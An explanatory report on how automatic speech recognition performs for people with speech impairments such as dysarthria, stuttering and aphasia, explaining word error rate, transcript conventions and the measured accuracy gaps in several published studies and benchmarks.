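# Disability bias in speech recognition for people with speech impairments, and its place in fairness research

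## What is speech recognition, and what would count as bias against speakers with speech impairments?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded or live speech into text. It is used in dictation programs, voice assistants, car controls and automatic captions, and it now makes few mistakes on clear recordings of fluent speakers. It makes far more for many people with a speech impairment, meaning any lasting condition that makes speech differ from what most listeners and systems expect, such as a stutter or the slurring that can follow a stroke. Some researchers call this a bias against disabled people, related to the better-known gaps between racial groups. Whether it counts as bias depends as much on how ASR works and how people count its errors as on what "bias" means.

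### From sound to text

A microphone signal is a long string of numbers that record air pressure thousands of times a second. Speech recognition software first converts it into a description of which frequencies are loud at each moment. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and many later systems build on, does this in the usual way. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), it takes 16,000 samples a second and analyzes them in 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. For each window, it measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. The result is a log-Mel spectrogram, a kind of picture with time along one side and frequency along the other, with a hundred columns for each second of sound. It does not mark where one word stops and the next begins.

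An encoder, a large neural network, then converts the columns into a shorter sequence of internal codes, each of which reflects a sound and the sounds around it. The encoder in *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) has 16 layers of a network type called the Conformer, which combines attention (for relations between distant moments) with convolution (for local patterns). It merges neighbouring columns until each code covers 80 milliseconds, and most layers relate codes across about ten seconds of speech. Encoders learn from recordings paired with transcripts, not from hand-written rules. IBM's model was trained on about 60,000 hours of recordings and Whisper on about 680,000, and an encoder learns poorly whatever is rare in its training recordings.

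The decoder turns codes into words. In the simplest kind, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network picks a piece of a word or a blank for every code, then merges repeats and drops the blanks, so that C, C, blank, A, T, T becomes CAT. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, that each pick does not depend on the picks before it, so a plain CTC system has no built-in information about which word is likely to follow another. Engineers often add that information from another source. Kingsbury and colleagues did so by training their encoder partly to match the word predictions of a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots.

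Other decoders write the transcript one piece at a time. At each step, the decoder estimates P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X), the probability of the next piece yᵢ given the earlier pieces and the audio X. Radford and colleagues call theirs "an audio-conditional language model", since it predicts text as a language model does but also uses the audio. Some recent systems use an LLM as the decoder, with a small network called a projector to convert the encoder's codes into something the LLM can take as input. *Text-only adaptation in LLM-based ASR through text denoising* (2026) gives an example. For the spoken words "yes that would be", the projector's output may resemble "mmy Z YesssS S SGS that Will B be S S", from which the LLM must reconstruct the clean sentence.

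This arrangement is accurate, but a decoder that predicts likely text keeps producing it when the audio is faint or strange. Text in a transcript that corresponds to nothing in the audio is generally called hallucination. Early versions of Whisper, for example, inserted plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many of the training transcripts had included the speaker's name. Radford and colleagues got rid of this with a further round of training.

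A live system has one more component, an endpointer, which estimates when the speaker has finished. It can mistake a long silence in the middle of a word for the end of a sentence. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026), people who stutter reported that voice assistants stopped listening while they were still trying to speak. When this happens, even an excellent encoder and decoder can't transcribe the rest of the sentence, because they never receive it.

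*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of speech recognisers that covered 86 systems by late March 2026. The best system got about 5.4% of words wrong on average across the ranking's short English recordings. Systems that paired a Conformer encoder with a decoder that writes the text piece by piece, such as an LLM, did best. The recordings come from audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls, TED talks, the European Parliament and similar sources. None of the twelve datasets is a collection of impaired speech, so a person with slurred speech can learn very little from the 5.4% figure.

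### What the impairments sound like

Dysarthria is slurred, weak or slow speech caused by impaired control of the speech muscles. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, strokes, head injuries and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. *Dysarthria in Adults*, a clinical guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), lists the signs therapists listen for. These can include blurred consonants, distorted vowels, flat pitch, air escaping through the nose, a breathy or harsh voice, and short rushes of words with silences in odd places. Estimates of how common dysarthria is span wide ranges: 44–88% of people with Parkinson's disease, 22–58% of people who have just had a stroke, and 40–51% of people with multiple sclerosis at some point in the disease.

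Stuttering disrupts the flow of speech. The speaker repeats sounds or words, draws a sound out, or has a block, which is a moment of being unable to get a word out. People who stutter know exactly what they want to say, according to the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD). More than 3 million Americans stutter, about 1% of the population, according to NIDCD's *Quick Statistics About Voice, Speech, Language*. Many children who stutter grow out of it, but as many as one in four do not.

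Aphasia is a loss of the ability to produce or understand language, usually after a stroke. It affects words more than sounds. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and leave out small words; NIDCD gives the example "Walk dog" for "I will take the dog for a walk". With Wernicke's aphasia, speech flows, but the sentences may make no sense and may contain invented words, such as "gleeble" for a fork, according to the American Stroke Association's *Types of Aphasia*. About 2 million people in the United States have aphasia, and nearly 180,000 more acquire it each year.

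Dysphonia is a disorder of the voice itself. The voice is too weak, hoarse or strained (NIDCD, *Nearly 1 in 12 Children Ages 3–17 Has a Disorder*), but the words and their order may be normal. About 7.6% of US adults report a voice problem in the past year, and only 4.0% report one that lasted a week or more. Neither figure is a count of people with a lasting impairment, since even the second must include many temporary cases.

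Deaf people's speech belongs on the list, but most people with hearing loss are not part of this group. According to WHO's *Deafness and hearing loss* (2026), 430 million people need rehabilitation for disabling hearing loss, but most of them lost some hearing in later life and speak much as they always did. The relevant speakers are chiefly those who learned to talk without hearing speech well. Their vowels, pitch or timing may sound unusual. Some deaf people do not speak at all and use sign language instead. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people also rely on speech recognition for captions, but errors in captioning fluent speakers are a separate problem from errors in recognising deaf people's speech.

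These figures can't meaningfully be added together because some are American and some global, they cover different periods, and one person may have more than one condition. A stroke, for example, can cause both dysarthria and aphasia.

People with the same diagnosis can also sound very different. In *Heterogeneity of Dysarthria in Parkinson's Disease*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, listeners sorted speakers with the disease by ear, and six distinct groups emerged. Some speakers were harsh and hoarse, others fast, others strained. When the speakers tried to speak more clearly, loudly or slowly, the results varied from person to person. Slow speech helped fewer of them than clear or loud speech did, so advising a disabled user to slow down for a speech recognizer may not help. *Dysarthria Subgroups in Talkers with Huntington's Disease* used a similar method and found four groups, although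 individual listeners made anywhere from four to thirteen.

Measured scores also vary widely among speakers with the same condition. In *An automatic measure for speech intelligibility in dysarthrias*, Tröger, Dörr and colleagues (2024) turned transcripts from Google's recogniser into an intelligibility score. The 46 healthy Czech speakers averaged 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.04, while the 16 Czech speakers with ALS averaged 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.29. An ALS speaker one standard deviation above the group's average would therefore score as well as a typical healthy speaker, and one the same distance below would score about 0.3. The ALS sample is small, but its scores vary too much for a single average to describe them well.

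A person's speech can also vary from one situation to another. ASHA tells clinicians to ask how speaking changes with fatigue, time of day and the timing of medication. Most of the 40 people who stutter surveyed by Toyin and colleagues said that their stutter got markedly worse in formal or high-pressure situations and with certain listeners. A recogniser may therefore make fewer errors on a recording made in a quiet laboratory with a friendly researcher than when the same person uses it in a job interview.

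### Counting the errors

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). Someone first writes a reference transcript of the recording. A program then lines up the recogniser's output with it and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. Changes come as substitutions (S), where one word stands in place of another, deletions (D), where a spoken word is missing, and insertions (I), where the output has a word that nobody spoke. The total goes over N, the number of words actually spoken:

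WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a person says "please call my sister today" and the transcript reads "please do call my sitter". The word "do" is an insertion, "sitter" is a substitution for "sister", and the missing "today" is a deletion. That makes three errors on five spoken words, a word error rate (WER) of 60%.

WER can usually be read as the percentage of words the system got wrong, but it can exceed 100% because insertions, unlike deletions and substitutions combined, can outnumber the spoken words. If the same five words are transcribed as "please call my sister today and tell her I will come", every spoken word is right, but the six insertions give a WER of 6/5, or 120%. An empty transcript would score better, at 100%. A recogniser that hallucinates many words on a few recordings can therefore raise the average WER for a whole group of speakers, and a high WER alone does not show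 whether the system missed words or made them up.

WER also doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. Tabrej and colleagues contrast "to" for "two", which a reader would hardly notice, with "except" for "accept", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. Each counts as one substitution. WER also counts differences of style that no reader would call mistakes, so researchers usually standardize both transcripts before scoring them. Radford and colleagues found that this cut WER by up to half on several datasets. The leaderboard's version removes capitals, punctuation and fillers such as "um". This is harmless for most speakers, but it is much harder to decide what to remove from transcripts of people who stutter.

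### What the speaker said, and what the speaker meant

An intended transcript records what the speaker meant to say. A verbatim transcript records every repeated and broken sound as the speaker produced it. ASHA gives "I w-w-w-want a drink" as an example of a stuttered sentence. The intended version has four words. The verbatim version has seven, if one counts each broken "w" as a word. Here is how three possible outputs score against each:

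| Recogniser's output | WER against the intended version (4 words) | WER against the verbatim version (7 words) |
|---|---|---|
| I want a drink | 0% | 43% (3 deletions) |
| I w w w want a drink | 75% (3 insertions) | 0% |
| I would want a drink | 25% (1 insertion) | 43% (1 substitution, 2 deletions) |

The same output can score perfectly or very badly depending on the reference transcript. I think most users would agree that the third row is the one to worry about, because "would" is clearly a misrecognition. Verbatim scoring still gives that row the same score as the clean sentence in the first row.

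The better convention depends on what the transcript is for. In the survey by Toyin and colleagues, people who stutter generally found intended transcripts more useful because they want to send the message. The 30 speech therapists who answered preferred verbatim ones because they assess the repetitions. Researchers often do not say which convention they are using. The same team reviewed 228 papers on stuttered speech and judged that about 59% of the work on recognising it aimed at intended transcripts, mostly without saying so. For about 7% of the work, they could not tell which kind it aimed at. Two published error rates for stuttered speech may therefore measure different things.

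The choice of transcript matters less for pure dysarthria or dysphonia, since the speaker has usually produced the intended words, only with altered sounds. Scoring against the intended words is much more of a problem in aphasia. If a speaker says "Walk dog" and the recogniser writes "walk dog", the transcription is perfect, but scoring it against "I will take the dog for a walk" gives seven errors in eight words, or 88%. That eight-word sentence is also someone else's interpretation of what the speaker meant, and a listener may be unable to tell what "gleeble" means without seeing a fork on the table. Verbatim scoring makes more sense here if the aim is to test the recogniser, though it doesn't measure whether the speaker got the message across.

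### The size of a gap

Once both groups have an error rate, one can subtract or divide, and the two can point in opposite directions. Take an invented case in which a company releases a better recogniser:

| | Typical speakers | Speakers with impairments | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5% | 40% | 35 points | 8 |
| New version | 2% | 24% | 22 points | 12 |

Whether the gap has narrowed depends on how it is measured. The difference in error rates shrank from 35 percentage points to 22, but the ratio grew from 8 to 12, because typical speakers' errors fell by 60% while those of speakers with impairments fell by only 40%. The company can correctly say that it has cut the gap by more than a third, and its critics can correctly say that the gap has grown by half.

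Another option is to compare the percentage of words recognized correctly, ignoring insertions. This rises from 95% to 98% for typical speakers and from 60% to 76% for speakers with speech impairments, so the ratio between the two groups falls from 1.58 to 1.29.

For somebody dictating an email, the difference between the two groups' error rates is probably more informative, since it gives the number of extra corrections per hundred words. The ratio better shows which group has gained most from progress, but it becomes unstable when the better-served group makes almost no errors. If typical speakers' error rate fell from 2% to 1% and nothing else changed, the ratio would double. The only safe practice is to report both error rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

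### What "bias" means

In this report, a speech recogniser is biased against speakers with speech impairments if it is systematically less accurate for them, whether or not anyone intended it. A single garbled message does not count as bias. Nor does a gap caused by the way the comparison was made, for instance because the disabled speakers had worse microphones or because the scorer compared a stuttered sentence with the wrong kind of reference transcript.

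Poor recognition of people with speech impairments can count as bias because disability is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Recognisers also do badly with people who talk with their mouths full, but those people have no such protection. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, a person has a disability if an impairment substantially limits a major life activity, and the Act lists speaking and communicating among those activities. A slight hoarseness would probably not qualify, so the legally protected group is somewhat smaller than the group of people with any speech impairment.

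The definition of bias used here leaves out intent, as is usual in the field. Tabrej and colleagues use "performance bias" for substantially higher error rates in some demographic groups and trace it mainly to training data, without suggesting malice. Their list of affected groups covers accent and dialect, gender and age, but not disability. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) goes further and argues that recognisers trained on fluent, standardised speech carry into software the prejudice that people with atypical speech already meet in classrooms and job interviews. That may well be true, but the paper relies on other people's studies and makes no measurements of its own, and the narrower definition requires only a measured gap in error rates.

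The gap counts as bias under this definition even for severe dysarthria, which human strangers also find hard to understand. I do not see a good way to exempt such cases, because difficulty is not a fixed property of a voice. Tröger and colleagues treat intelligibility as dependent on the listener as well as the speaker, and a spouse or carer will often follow speech that a stranger cannot. Calling the gap bias does not settle whether a developer could have closed it or whether anyone has a duty to try.

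## How large is the accuracy gap, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Several commercial recognisers get fewer than 3% of words wrong when people with mild dysarthria read sentences aloud, but more than half wrong when people with severe dysarthria read similar sentences. Error rates for people with aphasia mostly fall between the two. All of these figures are for off-the-shelf recognisers, with no further training on impaired speech. Most of the figures come from a few dozen speakers or fewer, and a different task or scoring method can halve or double the measured gap.

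### Dysarthria

Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, compared eight commercial services. Four were conventional speech recognisers and four were multimodal large language models, which take sound as input as well as text. The recordings came from TORGO, a public collection in which eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS and seven control speakers mostly read English words and sentences from a screen. On 17 and 18 September 2025, the researchers sent each service the same 732 recordings of the eight dysarthric speakers, all at least three words long and made with a head-mounted microphone.

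Alsayegh and Masood grouped the speakers by TORGO's severity labels. They averaged the WER over all recordings in each group, counting any score above 100% as 100%.

| Service | Mild (2 speakers) | Moderate (2 speakers) | Severe (4 speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
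| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate system on mild dysarthria but was less accurate than AssemblyAI and Whisper on severe dysarthria, even though a language model can use context to guess at unclear words. The settings explain part of the shortfall. On 38 of the 284 severe recordings, GPT-4o wrote fluent text in a language other than English. When Alsayegh and Masood added an instruction to transcribe the speech verbatim in English, its WER on severe dysarthria fell from 60.1% to between 52.9% and 54.5%, depending on the wording. Similar instructions did not consistently help Google's Gemini models, and one instruction raised the WER of Gemini 2.5 Pro on moderate dysarthria from 22.5% to 27.1%.

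The table has no column for typical speakers because Alsayegh and Masood left out TORGO's control recordings. They rely instead on the error rates below 5% that recognisers reach on other collections of typical speech. This hardly matters for severe dysarthria, where the gap is more than 46 points for every service whether the controls' error rate would have been 1% or 5%. It matters a great deal for mild dysarthria, where the gap could be nothing or a point or two. Whisper's 1.6% for the mild group is well below the 5.4% that the best system averages on the public leaderboard of speech recognisers, which suggests that TORGO's sentences are easier than the leaderboard's recordings. The error rate for a control speaker reading those sentences might have been close to zero.

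The accuracy gap can be measured more reliably against a control group recorded in the same way. *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease* (Šubert, Tykalová and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 39 Czech speakers with Parkinson's disease, 39 with multiple system atrophy and 39 healthy people of similar age and sex. Multiple system atrophy is a degenerative disease that resembles Parkinson's disease but gets worse faster. Everyone talked for about two minutes on a topic of their choice, and Whisper large-v2 transcribed the recordings. Its word error rate was 13.6% for the controls, 14.8% for the people with Parkinson's disease and 37.9% for those with multiple system atrophy.

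The 1.2-point difference for Parkinson's disease comes from participants who had not yet taken medication for it and whose speech was still good. It does not show that speech recognition works almost as well for everyone with the disease. On a standard clinical scale, where a higher number means worse speech, these participants averaged 0.6, against 1.8 for the people with multiple system atrophy and 0.1 for the controls. Both patient groups had had symptoms for about four years. The severity of a person's speech impairment seems to affect accuracy much more than which disease they have or how long they have had symptoms.

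A larger sample comes from the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, which collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) used part of it for a competition, described in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, and first tested several public models without further training. Whisper large-v2 did best, with a WER of 15.0% on one group of 50 speakers and 17.8% on another. The newer Whisper large-v3 did worse on both, at 21.1% and 22.8%.

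Zheng and colleagues scored generously, comparing each output with two reference transcripts, one with the speaker's repetitions and self-corrections and one without, and keeping the lower WER. Speakers with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the test speech. The 17.8% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often an unadapted recogniser makes errors on the speech of people with mostly Parkinson's-related speech problems, but it does not measure a gap because there was no control group.

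Moya-Galé, Walsh and Goudarzi (2022), in *Automatic Assessment of Intelligibility in Noise in Parkinson Disease*, found no reliable gap when they compared Google's recogniser with human listeners. They asked 20 people with mild to moderate dysarthria from Parkinson's disease and 20 healthy people to read short sentences into their phones, then mixed each recording with the babble of other voices. How often Google transcribed a sentence at least as well as the average of three listeners did not differ reliably between the two groups. This doesn't show that Google is equally accurate for both groups, because the comparison is with listeners and not with the words spoken. If dysarthria lowers Google's and the listeners' accuracy by ten points each, Google still matches the listeners as often as before, but it transcribes the speakers with dysarthria less accurately. A study with 20 speakers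 in each group could also have missed a modest difference.

### Aphasia

People with aphasia may pronounce sounds clearly but leave words out or get them wrong. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech*, Barberis, De Clercq and colleagues (2024) recorded Dutch speakers at home describing a picture. They scored the transcripts of 45 people with aphasia after a stroke and 29 healthy controls. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for the controls. The team's own recogniser, which they had trained on Belgian Dutch, had WERs of 24.5% and 12.0%.

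The gap is similar for both systems, at 13.4 percentage points for Whisper and 12.5 for the Dutch recogniser. But the error rate for people with aphasia is 1.5 times the controls' rate with Whisper and 2.0 times with the Dutch recogniser, because the Dutch recogniser cut errors by about half for controls but by only about a third for people with aphasia. Whisper also got a quarter of the controls' words wrong, so many of its errors probably came from the language and the recordings rather than from aphasia.

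The two groups' scores overlapped widely. Whisper's WER ranged from 5.1% to 102% among people with aphasia and from 7.2% to 86.0% among the controls, so it transcribed at least one person with aphasia more accurately than any control. Barberis and colleagues add that some participants probably also had dysarthria, so aphasia alone may not account for the whole difference.

### An audit of six services, scored several ways

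In this field, an audit is a test by outsiders of whether a product works equally well for different groups. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, a FAccT conference paper, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited speech recognition for people with aphasia and examined how the usual auditing methods can mislead. They took interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive in which people retell stories and describe pictures, and cut them into stretches of uninterrupted speech. After filtering, they had 4,342 recordings from 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 controls, all native English speakers.

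In October 2023 the researchers sent every recording to Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (Whisper) and Rev AI. The paper appeared in 2026, so its error rates describe systems that were nearly three years old at publication.

The team first calculated WER in the usual way. They removed capitals, punctuation, fillers such as "um", and broken and repeated words from both transcripts, then pooled each group's words and calculated one WER per group. All six services did worse for people with aphasia. Rev AI made the fewest errors on their speech and Microsoft the most. The table shows three of the six services alongside results from the other studies that report a WER for a control group.

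| Study and condition | Speakers (impaired / control) | System | WER, impaired | WER, control | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Šubert and colleagues, Parkinson's disease | 39 / 39 | Whisper large-v2 | 14.8% | 13.6% | 1.2 points | 1.1 |
| Šubert and colleagues, multiple system atrophy | 39 / 39 | Whisper large-v2 | 37.9% | 13.6% | 24.3 points | 2.8 |
| Barberis and colleagues, aphasia | 45 / 29 | Whisper large-v3 | 38.4% | 25.0% | 13.4 points | 1.5 |
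| Barberis and colleagues, aphasia | 45 / 29 | Dutch recogniser | 24.5% | 12.0% | 12.5 points | 2.0 |
| Mei and colleagues, aphasia | 321 / 216 | Rev AI | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 2.0 |
| Mei and colleagues, aphasia | 321 / 216 | Whisper | 14% | 6% | 8 points | 2.3 |
| Mei and colleagues, aphasia | 321 / 216 | Microsoft | 17% | 9% | 8 points | 1.9 |

Mei and colleagues criticise auditors for cleaning the text in only one way. They scored the same transcripts at five levels of cleaning, from none to removing fillers, broken words, repeated words and repeated phrases. Without cleaning, Rev AI's average WER was 78% for people with aphasia and 42% for controls. Removing fillers alone lowered these rates to 20% and 10%, so the gap fell from 36 points to 10. Most services leave out "um" automatically, so each one in the reference transcript counts as a deletion, which probably explains much of the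 drop. Heavier cleaning changed the averages by a few points at most for nearly every service, but it did change how some services ranked.

Six people with aphasia from a Boston support group were also asked which version of the transcript they would want, and all of them chose the most heavily cleaned one as closest to what they had meant to say. Six people cannot represent everyone with aphasia, but their preference is a better basis for the choice than an engineer's default. Some also wanted a rougher transcript during speech therapy, as a record of progress. Five of the seven people surveyed said speech recognition worked "moderately well" for them, and only one said "not well at all".

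They also criticise treating people with aphasia as one group. Averaged over the six services, WER was 7% for the controls, 13% for people with fluent aphasia, who produce full sentences with wrong words in them, and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. WER by type ranged from 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild form in which people mainly have trouble finding words, to 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe, with Broca's aphasia at 21.5%. The best product also depends on the type. Whisper ranked third of six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, though only 12 speakers had the global form.

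Their remaining criticism is of using WER alone. Whisper hallucinated text in 56 of the recordings that the team checked by hand, 53 of them by people with aphasia, and WER does not distinguish hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. The controls also scored better on all nine other measures the team calculated.

Two more choices in the audit change the gap by as much as some of these, although Mei and colleagues present them as checks that leave the findings intact. One is whether to pool all of a group's words or average over recordings, using the same transcripts. Whisper's WER is 14% for people with aphasia and 6% for controls when the words are pooled, a gap of 8 points. Averaging over recordings, which gives a five-word answer as much weight as a long story, raises the rates to 23% and 10%, a gap of 13 points.

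The size of the gap also depends on whether researchers match the two groups. The team paired 1,224 recordings by people with aphasia with 1,224 control recordings that were similar in the speaker's age, sex, race and education, the background noise and the number of words. In this matched set, Google's WER was 10% for people with aphasia and 9% for controls, Rev AI's was 9% and 7%, and AssemblyAI's was 14% and 9%. All six services still had higher error rates for people with aphasia, by one to five points, compared with six to nine in the full set. The differences remained statistically significant but were only about a third as large.

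The number of words is probably the main reason. People with aphasia spoke 27 words per recording on average, and controls spoke 100. Matching recordings by length therefore favours more talkative people with aphasia and shorter answers from controls. People with global aphasia supplied 2.2% of the aphasia recordings before matching and 0.8% after, while the share from people with anomic aphasia rose from 33% to 41%. Speaking in short bursts is part of aphasia, so matching on length removes some of the effect the audit was meant to measure.

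The full set is closer to what users would experience, but it mixes the effect of aphasia with differences in age, race and education. In a regression that controls for those factors, as well as length, noise and the share of silence, the estimated effect of aphasia is 6.6 points on the full set and 4.5 on the matched set. A fair estimate of the gap is therefore roughly five to seven points for people with aphasia as a group, and much larger for non-fluent speakers.

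Even that may be too low for many users, because the audit left out some of the hardest speech. The team dropped every recording that contained an unintelligible word or had three words or fewer. They also replaced the default models from Microsoft and Google, which did very badly at first. Microsoft's had a WER of 79%, because it often mistook a long silence for the end of the recording and stopped transcribing. Google's, which frequently returned nothing, had a WER of 57%. The published figures come from a better model at each company, so a customer who kept the default settings would have seen far worse results.

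### Stuttering, voice disorders and deaf speech

Comparable figures for stuttering, dysphonia and deaf speech are harder to find. Mei and colleagues cite earlier audits that found worse recognition for people who stutter and for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. For stuttering, the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the reference transcript includes the repetitions. In the Illinois competition data, 85% of Whisper's transcripts scored the same whether or not the reference included repetitions and self-corrections, about 12% scored better against the reference without them, and about 3% scored better against the reference with them. Most of those speakers had Parkinson's disease, and only seven produced very long runs of stuttering, so the choice would affect many more recordings among people who stutter. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) also scores atypical speech against two references.

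The results for Parkinson's disease give limited evidence about dysphonia, since the disease often makes the voice soft, breathy or hoarse. Most of the 20 patients whom Moya-Galé and colleagues recorded complained of these symptoms, and Google did as well as the listeners about as often for them as for healthy speakers. This is a reason to expect a small gap for mild voice problems, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for severely strained voices or for people who were born deaf.

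Evidence on children is also limited. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria*, Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues ran five recognisers on the speech of 20 children to test whether the recognisers' scores correlated with those of human listeners, so they did not compare the children with others of the same age.

### The trend from 2008 to 2023

Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and five for other speech, according to earlier work that Zheng and colleagues cite. The ratio of the error rate for dysarthric speech to the rate for other speech therefore grew by two thirds (5/3 ≈ 1.67), whatever the starting values.

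The gap in percentage points almost certainly shrank over those fifteen years, even though the error rate fell by two-thirds for dysarthric speech and by four-fifths for other speech. If a is the error rate for dysarthric speech in 2008 and b the rate for other speech, the gap went from a − b to a/3 − b/5. It shrank if a was more than 1.2 times b, and the error rate for dysarthric speech was surely higher than that.

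These are the best results that researchers achieved, and the products on sale probably performed worse. The figure for dysarthric speech also comes from few speakers. According to Zheng and colleagues, the largest public English collection suitable for repeatable tests in those years was UASpeech, which has 16 speakers with dysarthria.

### Weaknesses of TORGO and UASpeech

UASpeech is a collection of single words. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that 16 speakers with dysarthria and 13 without each said 155 common words and 300 uncommon ones, in three sessions or "blocks". A recogniser can't use neighbouring words to help identify a single word, so an error rate on UASpeech is weak evidence of accuracy in dictation or conversation, although it may be relevant to one-word commands. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*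 (2025) uses TORGO partly because it includes sentences and speech prompted by pictures.

The usual way of testing on UASpeech probably understates the error rate for new users. Researchers train a recogniser on the first and third blocks and test it on the second. Each speaker's words are spread across all three blocks, so the recogniser has already trained on the voices in the test. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* reports this spread but still describes the speakers in the two sets as separate.

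TORGO has no standard split between training and test recordings. *Training Data Augmentation for Dysarthric Automatic Speech Recognition by Text-to-Dysarthric-Speech Synthesis* (2024) describes the common solution, which is to train on all speakers but one, test on that one, and repeat for each speaker. But the speakers read many of the same prompts, so a recogniser can get a slurred sentence right because it learned the sentence from another speaker. Zheng and colleagues avoided this in their competition by removing every test recording whose text also occurred in the training set.

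Off-the-shelf products are not trained on TORGO as part of the test, so its repeated prompts should not help them. But TORGO has been public for many years, and outsiders cannot check whether a company has trained on it.

A less visible flaw is that the recordings of the dysarthric speakers and the controls differ in background noise or equipment, which affects any comparison between the two groups. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech*, tested programs designed to tell dysarthric from typical speech. They used only the parts of the recordings in which nobody was speaking. Most of the programs did as well as they had on speech, or better, so they must have been picking up these differences in the recordings.

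That experiment tested classifiers, but its result also matters for speech recognisers. Some of the difference in WER between dysarthric speakers and controls in TORGO or UASpeech may come from differences in rooms or microphones. The experiment does not show whether this would widen or narrow the measured gap. AphasiaBank seems less vulnerable, since Mei and colleagues measured the background noise in the recordings they used and found it slightly louder for the controls.

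TORGO's severity labels are also less reliable than they look in a results table. Alsayegh and Masood warn that the labels do not come from a standard clinical assessment, but other researchers who use TORGO report that a speech therapist assessed the speakers with the Frenchay Dysarthria Assessment, which is a standard clinical test. Researchers group the speakers differently, too. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) sorts the same eight people into four levels and places one of the two speakers whom Alsayegh and Masood label "moderate" in a separate "moderate-severe" level. AssemblyAI's WER for moderate dysarthria is 18.2% under Alsayegh and Masood's grouping, but would be 10.5% under the other, with 27.5% for the moderate-severe speaker.

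### Small groups and unstable averages

Alsayegh and Masood's study included four speakers with severe dysarthria, for whom AssemblyAI's error rates were 36.3%, 48.1%, 56.1% and 64.8%. Its average for the group was 51.8%, but would have been about 59% without the speaker it transcribed best and about 46% without the speaker it transcribed worst. Removing the best-transcribed speaker would also put Whisper ahead of AssemblyAI by half a percentage point, so the ranking of the top two services depends on one participant.

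Larger test groups make error rates more reliable, but results can still vary by several points between groups. Zheng and colleagues drew two groups of 50 people at random from the same pool of contributors. The WER of Whisper large-v2 differed by nearly three points between the two groups, and that of an older model, wav2vec base, differed by more than five. Among the speakers with Parkinson's disease in the second group, the average WER per person was 18.5%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. Because the standard deviation is larger than the average, most of these speakers must have had a below-average WER, while a few had a much higher one.

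An average can also hide large differences between sentences. Across the eight services that Alsayegh and Masood tested, about 10% of the recordings of severely impaired speech were transcribed perfectly, and 28% reached the 100% WER ceiling, meaning they had at least as many errors as words. A person with a WER of around 60% may therefore get some sentences transcribed exactly and others not at all, rather than six wrong words in every ten throughout.

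Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,000 words for an eight-word sentence. Without the cap on error rates, that one output would have added more than 170 points to an average over 284 recordings.

Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested five Dutch recognisers on children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers. In most groups the median WER was lower than the mean, again because a minority of recordings had very high error rates. They recommend that researchers report the median and standard deviation alongside the mean.

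### Read speech and conversation

Speech recognisers make fewer errors when people read aloud than when they talk. For ordinary Dutch adults, the five recognisers that Patel and colleagues tested had WERs of 7% to 17% on read news and 20% to 54% on telephone conversations. Each recogniser's WER was two and a half to just over three times as high on the conversations, though the poorer sound of a telephone line must account for part of that. For people over 65, WER was 11 to 17 percentage points higher when they talked with a machine than when they read aloud, depending on the recogniser. None of these older speakers had a speech impairment, but they are about the age of many people with Parkinson's disease or aphasia.

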